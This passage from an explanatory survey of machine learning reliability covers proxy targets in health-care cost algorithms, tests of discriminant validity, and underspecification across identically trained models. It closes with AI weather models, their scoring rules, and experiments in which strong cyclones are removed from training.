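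Enrolment in the programme may also change what the records contain, an instance of decision dependency. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) used the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released and found that the errors from using cost as a proxy for illness differed between enrolled and unenrolled patients, possibly because closer supervision leads to more spending.

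None of these targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. A very sick patient who already has excellent care might gain less from an extra nurse than a moderately sick patient who has no care. Estimating that gain would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, which is much harder than adding up bills or diagnoses.

### Cost models in 2025 and 2026

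Costs remain a common target. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) reports that outreach programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically use models trained to predict high costs to choose patients. An article on the health-technology news site HIT Consultant (April 2026) recommends projected cost as a "practical proxy for clinical severity", on the grounds that illness scores and record-keeping vary too much between populations. That variation is a real problem, but equally sick people also get different amounts of care, and the argument doesn't address this.

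Some vendors now test their risk scores against more than costs. The actuarial firm Milliman evaluated the latest version of its scores on more than 17 million people. It measured how well the scores fit costs in the same way as an influential Society of Actuaries comparison, and it also checked how well they predict emergency visits and hospital stays.

Checking a target for bias doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that flagged total cost as a biased target using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available from Obermeyer's study. But the data must include alternative targets for those patients, and someone must suspect that the choice of target matters.

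American law gives hospitals less reason to look for discrimination in their decision tools than it seemed to in 2024. That year the Department of Health and Human Services prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" and required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools. The duty took effect in May 2025, but according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, the department's reorganisation and changed priorities have left enforcement uncertain. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* adds that many tools used in health care fall outside the rule's definition.

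KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the department has also stopped treating disparate impact as discrimination under Title VI, the civil-rights law for federally funded programmes. A rule has a disparate impact when it doesn't mention race but still puts one racial group at a disadvantage. A cost algorithm that has no access to race and passes over sicker Black patients fits that description.

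### How developers arrive at a target

Cost was a deliberate and defensible choice of target, but many targets emerge from a series of small compromises. Passi and Barocas observed one such series during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. A subsidiary of the company sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads.

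The staff agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Dealers differ in whom they accept, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect those decisions. The team then simplified the target to whether a score was above 500, because market research suggested that approval was much more likely above that score. The final target was a proxy for dealers' decisions, which were a proxy for whether someone could get a loan, which was a proxy for lead quality.

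The company had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of the cutoff. The models did little better than chance there, and the company halted the project.

Each step was reasonable, but together they changed who would benefit. The matching version might connect a person with a credit score of 480 to a dealer willing to lend, while the credit-score version would not refer that person to any dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching is fairer, since it would reproduce dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice, whereas a score threshold might send dealers customers they would otherwise have overlooked. The staff never explicitly debated these consequences.

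The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed made similar compromises. When choosing a target, they considered its validity (whether it measures what they want to know), predictability, simplicity, portability to other institutions, and the resources it required. They were flexible about validity but often strict about accuracy. One refused to go ahead with any model whose AUC was below 0.7. The researchers think accuracy was treated more strictly because it comes as a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

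One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function. This was so closely related to the blood measurements already in the model that the model may not have been predicting anything new, but the participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method. Another participant had a more complete measure of students' "engagement" but gave it up because engineers and product managers distrusted it when its results conflicted with their views.

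As a measure of medical need, total medical cost does very well on every criterion except validity. Models can predict it, anyone can understand it, every insurer has it, and collecting it costs nothing extra.

A project on coeliac disease shows how a good accuracy score can hide a bad specification. The model predicted test results well and was intended for everyone who came to a general clinic. Then the data scientist realised, unprompted by the model's performance, that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill. The team found no way round this and dropped the project.

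### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for this kind of error. The user lists one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for what the algorithm should predict, and an impermissible one, such as race or a different illness. The algorithm passes if there is good evidence that

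E[loss on the impermissible outcome] > E[loss on Yⱼ] for every permissible outcome Yⱼ

The algorithm's scores should predict each permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. Some ability to predict the impermissible outcome is acceptable, since the two kinds of outcome may be correlated.

The test first converts the algorithm's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome, using data set aside for this step. It then calculates a loss for each person and outcome. One option is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A 90% prediction has a log loss of 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it doesn't. If there are three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the test ranks each person's four losses from lowest to highest. If the outcomes were interchangeable, the impermissible one would have an average rank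 of 2.5. The algorithm passes when the impermissible outcome's average rank is higher than chance would plausibly produce. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of people and better than all three for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. Another model, trained to make race hard to recover from its scores, also failed.

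The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. If the scores were random numbers, converting them would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For a white student, the loss would be 0.07 on race and about 0.69 on grades, so race would seem better predicted even though the scores contained no information about it. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to avoid such distortions, but this one remains.

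The first model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, which supports Coston's concern because AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is. The case against the model trained to hide race is less clear. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, so its failure may be due largely to the imbalanced data.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and could not establish that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. With race as the impermissible outcome, COMPAS narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that passing would not have vindicated COMPAS, because re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime and an algorithm can pass by predicting a poor proxy well. The law-school analysis has a similar limit,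 since students' grades depend partly on which school admitted them.

The result also depends on what the user lists as impermissible. Looking for race in the scores would have revealed little about the health-care algorithm, because the average score was at the 50th percentile for White patients and the 52nd for Black patients. To catch the error this way, somebody would have had to list total cost as impermissible, even though the developers had trained the algorithm to predict it.

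## Identically trained models that differ outside the test set

The pneumonia and health-cost models learned to predict the wrong thing. A model can also fail when its target is right, because its training examples fit several rules and nothing in the training favours the one its designers want. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training the same model many times and comparing the copies. They tested models that analyse photographs, medical images, text, hospital records and genetic data.

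One arbitrary choice in training a neural network is the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the training examples. Developers seldom care which seed they use, because copies trained with different seeds score nearly the same on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues found that such copies can behave quite differently on other data.

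### A set of equally good models

D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of the paper, use the word "pipeline" for the whole procedure of training and checking a model. Let F be the set of models a pipeline could return, and let R(f) be the expected loss of model f, its average penalty on new cases from the training source. The near-best models form the set

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R(f_best) + ε}

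Here f_best is the model with the lowest expected loss and ε is a small tolerance. D'Amour and colleagues describe F* in words. *A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025) defines a similar set with an explicit tolerance and uses its other common name, the Rashomon set.

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. The held-out test can't distinguish them, so the random seed or some other arbitrary detail of training determines which one it returns. R(f) averages only over cases that the training source produces, so two members of F* can both have low loss and still give opposite answers on cases the source never produces.

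An equation with two unknowns has the same difficulty. Both x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 solve x + y = 10. Anyone who needs only the sum can use either solution, but x − y is 0 in one and 8 in the other.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the wrong cue. Their examples include a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that wasn't in the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would score worse and so fall outside F*. Every well-trained copy would use the ink and be unreliable in a clinic where nobody had marked the skin yet. The asthma rule in the pneumonia records was also a structural failure.

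The imaginary photos of cows and camels can produce either problem. If every cow stands on grass, the choice between the shape rule and the background rule is arbitrary. If a few photos break the pattern but the background rule still scores higher, every copy of the model will probably learn the background rule.

Retraining helps to tell the two apart, since copies that differ in their defects point to underspecification. Copies that share the same defects are harder to interpret. D'Amour and colleagues mostly changed only the seed, which explores a small part of F*, so the copies may agree because of some other tendency of the training method.

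### Two epidemics with the same first weeks

The simplest example in the paper has only two unknown numbers. The SIR model of an epidemic divides N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

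dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts from that period reveal little else. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. In a city of a million people with ten infected on day 0, the first pair of values gives about 545 infected people on day 20 and the second about 542, a difference too small for any real case count to detect.

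Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀, where R₀ = β × D is the number of people one infected person infects at the start. Solving the equations for that moment gives

peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

In the first version, R₀ is 3 and infections peak at about 30% of the population, or 300,000 people at once. In the second, R₀ is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%, or 45,000 people. A city planning hospital beds would get two estimates that differ more than sixfold, even though both models fit its data equally well.

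D'Amour and colleagues generated early case counts from this model and then fitted β and D by gradient descent, which changes the numbers in small steps until the error stops falling. The starting value of D determined which pair they got. Nothing was wrong with the target, the data or the equations, and few tasks are narrower than this one. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would. If doctors find that it is about ten days, β has to be about 0.3. Epidemiologists who advise governments use such outside data, on how the virus behaves in patients and how often people meet.

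### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks a required behaviour that the held-out test does not measure. Someone must first state the requirement in a form that a test could prove false, such as "accuracy does not depend on the make of camera". D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test.

A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and scores each group separately. It can reveal a weakness that the average score hides. It requires a record of who belongs to which group and enough people in each. It can't reveal anything about people who are missing from the test set.

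A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred pictures or images from another camera. It measures the model's average performance on those data, but a low score doesn't identify the cue the model relied on.

A contrastive test is better for that. It changes one thing about an individual input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, for example when "a man is walking" becomes "a woman is walking". The tester has to know the correct response to the change, and an edited input may be unlike anything the model would receive in use.

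Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues ran 12 stress tests on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Results from most pairs of tests had little correlation unless both tests probed the same weakness.

### Photographs, eyes and skin

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using different random seeds. On the held-out test the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two copies that score the same on ordinary pictures could plausibly score 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. For each kind of corruption the team reports, the correlation between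 accuracy on corrupted and ordinary pictures was indistinguishable from zero, though 50 copies may be too few to detect a modest correlation.

Some of the spread between copies is due to chance, because any finite test suits some copies better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) presents a formula that removes this effect. It estimates that the true accuracies of identically trained networks have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points on ImageNet, which is less than their test scores suggest. The same paper found that the copies varied more on test data that differed from the training data.

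D'Amour and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the spread in accuracy among identically trained models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. If the models' errors had fallen at random, a spread as large as the one observed would have had a probability of 0.002. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the probability was 0.203, which is unremarkable. The team uses these probabilities to describe the data and does not claim a formal test.

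The medical evidence is thinner because it comes from ten copies of one network, tested on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The network grades photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes, and the copies differed only in the random start of the last training stage. Their AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

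The skin results are weaker still. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions seemed to vary more on some skin types than on the whole test set. The team shuffled the skin-type labels to measure how much variation chance alone would produce. Chance easily explained the result for three of the four types the team reports, including one that had looked suspicious (p = 0.29). Only type IV stood out, at p = 0.03. With four independent tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

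### Genes, sentences and blood tests

A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variants in a cluster predict a trait about equally well, and researchers usually keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues predicted pressure inside the eye, which matters for glaucoma, from 129 such clusters. They built 1,000 scores, one with the variants that standard software chose and 999 with variants picked at random.

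The training data came from 82,309 British people. On 9,662 other British people, all the scores did about equally well, with the standard choice slightly ahead. On 14,898 people whose genes placed them outside the British group, the results varied far more, and the standard choice did no better than the rest. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135. In British people, a variant that has no effect on eye pressure may often occur alongside one that does. The two may not occur together in other groups, and British data alone can hardly distinguish them.

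The largest experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018 with 340 million adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, BERT learned to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and books. D'Amour and colleagues ran the pretraining five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the other was to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

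To test for reliance on gender, the team measured, for example, how much more similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". It then correlated this difference with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

| Task | Score on the ordinary test | Correlation with job statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
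| Pronouns | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Earlier work had compared different types of pronoun model and found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. A model's reliance on gender was only weakly related to its ordinary score, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, which means that an accurate model doesn't need to rely heavily on gender.

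Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns. The team measured this with an F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them. They warned that the test's assumptions probably don't hold, and they had only five pretraining runs to compare.

Models that predict sudden kidney damage up to 48 hours ahead disagreed in a different way. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have a routine creatinine test in the morning, while extra tests later in the day often mean that staff are worried. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the patient's risk, but this link depends on the hospital's habits.

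D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, then altered the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant. Average performance changed little. For the early-morning records, the gap between the best and worst version grew from 1.2 to at most 2.0 points on a 100-point scale. But when the team moved early-morning records to the afternoon, one version changed 1,794 of its individual decisions and another, which differed only in its seed, changed 1,970. The two versions had only 526 of these changes in common. Each changed its decision for about one early-morning test in 200, so most patients would notice nothing, but the seed largely determined which patients were affected.

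### Broader pretraining as a remedy

These models may have differed because their training data was too limited. Hundreds of millions of varied pictures should include blur, odd angles and strange backgrounds, so copies of a network trained on them should handle such images more consistently. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with BiT, a much larger network pretrained on Google's JFT-300M collection and then trained on ImageNet. They repeated only the ImageNet stage, 30 times. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

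| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The reply is right for anyone choosing between the two networks, because an unlucky copy of BiT is far better on damaged pictures than a lucky copy of ResNet-50. But the BiT copies still differ from one another, and their accuracies varied more than ResNet-50's on ObjectNet and on pictures with altered contrast. Two copies of BiT gave different answers to 25% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 9% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. For ResNet-50 the figures were 51% and 25%. Since all 30 copies of BiT started from the same pretrained network, the experiment can't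 show how much variation a second pretraining run would have added.

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) scored more than 500 models on five properties, including accuracy on shifted data and the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model raised the overall score, as did adding training data or combining several models. But the five properties were largely independent, so a good score on one did little to predict the others.

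Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that scale can't supply all the knowledge a model needs. If the examples for a task don't show which cue matters, somebody has to add that knowledge. A bird classifier should go by shape and ignore the background, but colour and texture may be the better guide for traffic signs or medical scans. They trained several models on the same questions about pictures and forced each to use different features. Three of the models gave the same answers to most of the test questions while relying on different parts of the picture. Choosing between such models for a new setting still required data from that setting or an expert's judgement.

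Pretraining a large language model many times is expensive, so the recent evidence comes from small ones. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The pretraining text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

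On new questions of the same kind, the median model got 89% right. On questions that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Just two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, so choosing models by that loss would have missed most of them. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

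Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the world. When they trained two weak models to imitate the internal activity of a strong one, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Imitating the strong model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates had no effect. As with the epidemic, supplying the missing information solved most of the problem. Copying internal activity also worked in two small general-purpose language models, raising one's accuracy on two-step questions from 26% to 40%. An artificial world of cities differs greatly from the data used to train a commercial model, but pretraining in this experiment was itself underspecified, and the resulting differences carried over into the fine-tuned models.

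Other studies of language models differ on how much results vary with the seed. Yang and Park cite *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of models in five sizes with ten seeds each, as evidence that repeated runs typically reach similar performance. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varies greatly from seed to seed, even when they receive the training text in the same order. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning gave a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

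Larger models seem to be less sensitive to the random seed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fine-tuned five models to read bank cheques and found that results varied noticeably more between seeds for models with under a billion parameters than for those with two billion or more. It used only three seeds, and each seed also changed which cheques were in the training set.

The main alternative to broader training is to narrow the conditions of use. The two retinal copies behaved almost identically on the four familiar cameras, so a clinic that owns one of those cameras has little reason to care which copy it gets. But D'Amour and colleagues say that a key use of such a model is to help places with too few doctors, and the restriction would exclude some of them because they have other cameras. Limiting the genetic scores to British people would exclude the people for whom such scores already work worst.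 D'Amour and colleagues report that more than three-quarters of the people in widely used genetic studies have European ancestry, compared with less than a quarter of the world's population. Broad pretraining doesn't exclude these users and probably serves them better on average, but a developer still has to test the particular copy that will be used.

### Choosing between copies and comparing methods

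If copies differ, a developer can average their answers or pick the best copy. Averaging works well on ordinary pictures, where all the copies are good, but on pixelated pictures an average of all 50 ResNet-50 networks never beat the best single network. Finding that network requires labelled pixelated pictures, so somebody must have foreseen the problem.

Zuin and Veloso build a group of models that score equally well but rely on different features, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the new data are unlike the training data. This is a sensible precaution against underspecification, but it gives less protection against structural failure, because skin-cancer models that had all learned to look for ink could agree and be wrong.

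The problem also affects models that are still being adjusted after training. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied a method that adapts an image classifier to blurred pictures without labels, by making its predictions more confident. Five runs with different seeds reached nearly the same value of the quantity the method minimises, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest value was only 34.6% accurate. Keeping several adapted versions and combining their predictions improved accuracy by one to four percentage points in various tests.

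Differences between copies also make it harder to tell whether a new method is better than an old one. D'Amour and colleagues scored their five identically trained BERT models on a public test of social stereotypes. The best and worst differed by 3.35 points, more than the spread among the top six models on the test's leaderboard.

In medical imaging, more than 80% of papers that introduce a method claim that it beats earlier ones, according to Christodoulou, Maier-Hein and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*. They estimated the probability that the true order is the reverse of the reported one. It was above 5% in 86% of papers on classifying images and 53% of papers on outlining organs or tumours. That calculation did not include differences between seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims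 of Model Superiority*, added them. For outlining, the uncertainty in the gap between methods A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s is how much a method's score varies from image to image, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, n is the number of test images, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. Using more test images shrinks the first term but not the other two.

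With 100 test images and the values Sanchez and colleagues use (s = 0.197, r = 0.67, δ = 0.01), a method needs a lead of about 2.7 points to keep the risk of a false claim below 5% if seeds are ignored, and 3.5 points if they are included. With 1,000 images, it needs about 0.8 and 2.5 points, respectively. The value of δ comes from studies with only a few hundred images, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in large tests. The much smaller spread on ImageNet suggests the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a language-model project, similarly found by experiment that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error researchers usually quote.

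### Adding what doctors know

When several models score equally well, a developer should be able to require some further property without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with the kidney model by removing the time of day from its inputs. The new version scored 36.8, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for the versions that had the time. But the team could still recover the time of day from the new model's internal activity with 85% accuracy, presumably because other features, such as the choice of blood tests, revealed it.

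Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, added medical knowledge directly. They used the records of 85,432 Americans treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Their model, a large collection of decision trees, had an AUC of 0.77, but its predicted chance of survival went up and down as the cancer stage rose, whereas doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, if everything else stays the same.

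The researchers surveyed five clinicians about the direction of each feature's effect and chose nine features, including age, tumour stage and the level of a protein called PSA, for which an increase should never raise the predicted chance of survival. They then retrained the model under these nine constraints. The erratic curves disappeared and the AUC was still 0.77. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one, and with larger training sets they were about equal. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge made the model worse, so not just any constraint would have fitted the data.

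This is good evidence that the repair can work without a loss in performance, though it comes from one disease and one database. The repair also required a team of engineers and cancer specialists to agree on nine directions. To test whether clinicians could tell which model was better, Vallon and colleagues showed six of them explanations of predictions from both. The clinicians were more likely to prefer the constrained model when the two explanations differed more, but only one clinician reviewed each patient's case, so the experiment can't show how often they would have agreed with each other.

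A constraint of this kind fixes the direction of an effect, while training estimates its size from the data. In the pneumonia records, a rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would have conflicted with the recorded deaths and probably reduced accuracy on the held-out test. Training would most likely have set the asthma effect to zero, even though asthma greatly increases the risk without intensive care.

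## Weather forecasting: averaged storms and storms never seen

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to machine learning because its records largely avoid two problems found in hospital records. Doctors decide whom to test and treat, so hospital records have gaps and reflect those decisions. Weather records cover the same variables every day: temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at fixed places and heights. A forecast also doesn't change the weather, and anyone can check it within days.

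Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Stations, balloons and satellites leave much of the atmosphere unmeasured at any moment, so scientists run a physics-based weather model over past decades and keep correcting it towards the available observations. This gives a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour.

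### Ten days in forty steps

Traditional forecasts solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, described a Google DeepMind model that instead learned from 39 years of ERA5 weather data. It covers the world with a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator, with 227 numbers at each point. The input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and the output is the state six hours from now. The program then feeds that output back in as if it were an observation and takes another step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single chip.

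GraphCast's loss was the average squared difference between its forecast and ERA5 over up to twelve consecutive steps. Lam and colleagues tested the model on later years against ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, the leading physics-based system of its kind. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length.

Weather centres soon began to run such models themselves. ECMWF's AIFS Single became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). That July, ECMWF (2025) added AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts that show a range of possible weather. ECMWF (2026) upgraded both in May 2026, on the same day as its physics-based system, which it still runs. In the United States, NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, has a single AI forecast, an AI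 ensemble and a hybrid that combines the AI ensemble with a physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the AI ensemble stays useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the physics-based ensemble, and that the hybrid beat both ensembles in early tests.

### A forecast of weather that never happens

Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike town A or town B. The wind will be 40 m/s in the town it strikes and 10 m/s in the other. A model that forecasts 25 m/s for both towns is wrong by 15 m/s in each, so its total squared error is 15² + 15² = 450 whichever town the storm strikes. A model that forecasts 40 m/s for one town and 10 m/s for the other has no error half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 30 m/s in both towns, for a total squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. Its average squared error is therefore 900.

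The model that forecasts 25 m/s therefore scores twice as well, although neither town will have that wind speed. If a harbour closes its cranes at 30 m/s, the cranes in both towns would stay open under this forecast. A forecast that places the storm in one town is penalised more because a storm in the wrong place counts as both a missed storm and a false alarm. Meteorologists call this the "double penalty".

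The same thing happens with any uncertain quantity Y. If a model forecasts the single number m, then

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (m − E[Y])²

Var(Y) is the variance of the weather, which the forecaster can't change. The second term is zero only when m is the average outcome. For rare events, the average is close to ordinary weather. If town A has a 10% chance of being struck, the best-scoring forecast there is 13 m/s, which looks like a breezy day.

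Lam and colleagues found this effect in GraphCast. Training it on more consecutive steps improved its scores several days ahead but made the forecasts blurrier, because small features become unpredictable first. They also tested whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead over HRES, whose equations produce sharp storms. When they blurred each forecast by the amount that minimised its error, GraphCast still did better in 88.0% of the 1,380 comparisons. Its lead therefore reflected better weather prediction as well as a better fit to the score, but a user who needed to know how hard the wind might blow still got a smoothed forecast.

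### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

The repair is to have the model produce many possible forecasts and to score them together. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises distance from the observed value. The second rewards spread, so a model gains nothing by making all its forecasts identical. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the forecast probabilities are the true ones.

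In the two-town example, forecasting 25 m/s everywhere has a CRPS of 15 in each town, or 30 in total. Committing to one town also averages 30, so the blurred forecast no longer has an advantage. A forecast that gives each town a 50% chance of 40 m/s and a 50% chance of 10 m/s has the best score, 15 in total.

This score also leaves out how the weather in different places is related, because it is calculated separately for each place. An ensemble scores 15 if half its forecasts put the storm at A and half put it at B. It also scores 15 if half put storms in both towns and half put none anywhere, though neither outcome is possible. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limit. In the Google DeepMind model it describes, a small set of random numbers alters the whole network for each forecast, instead of separate noise being added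 at each grid point. This encourages forecasts that make sense across the map, although the score doesn't require it.

ECMWF trained its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson report that it scored up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble for conditions above the surface. It was also better for temperature near the ground, but worse for wind near the ground when they compared both ensembles with weather station observations. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early indications of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and the AI ensemble fell further short. Lang and Magnusson suspect the cause was its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km.

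### Removing the strongest storms from training

A model trained on the right score still has to learn from the storms in its archive. Climate scientists call an extreme event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model.

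They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every map with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the standard five-point scale. For comparison, they trained other models on all the data, and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version with different random starts, then tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

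The models trained on strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that a storm would intensify for about a day and then nearly stop intensifying, with its pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models forecast that it would weaken.

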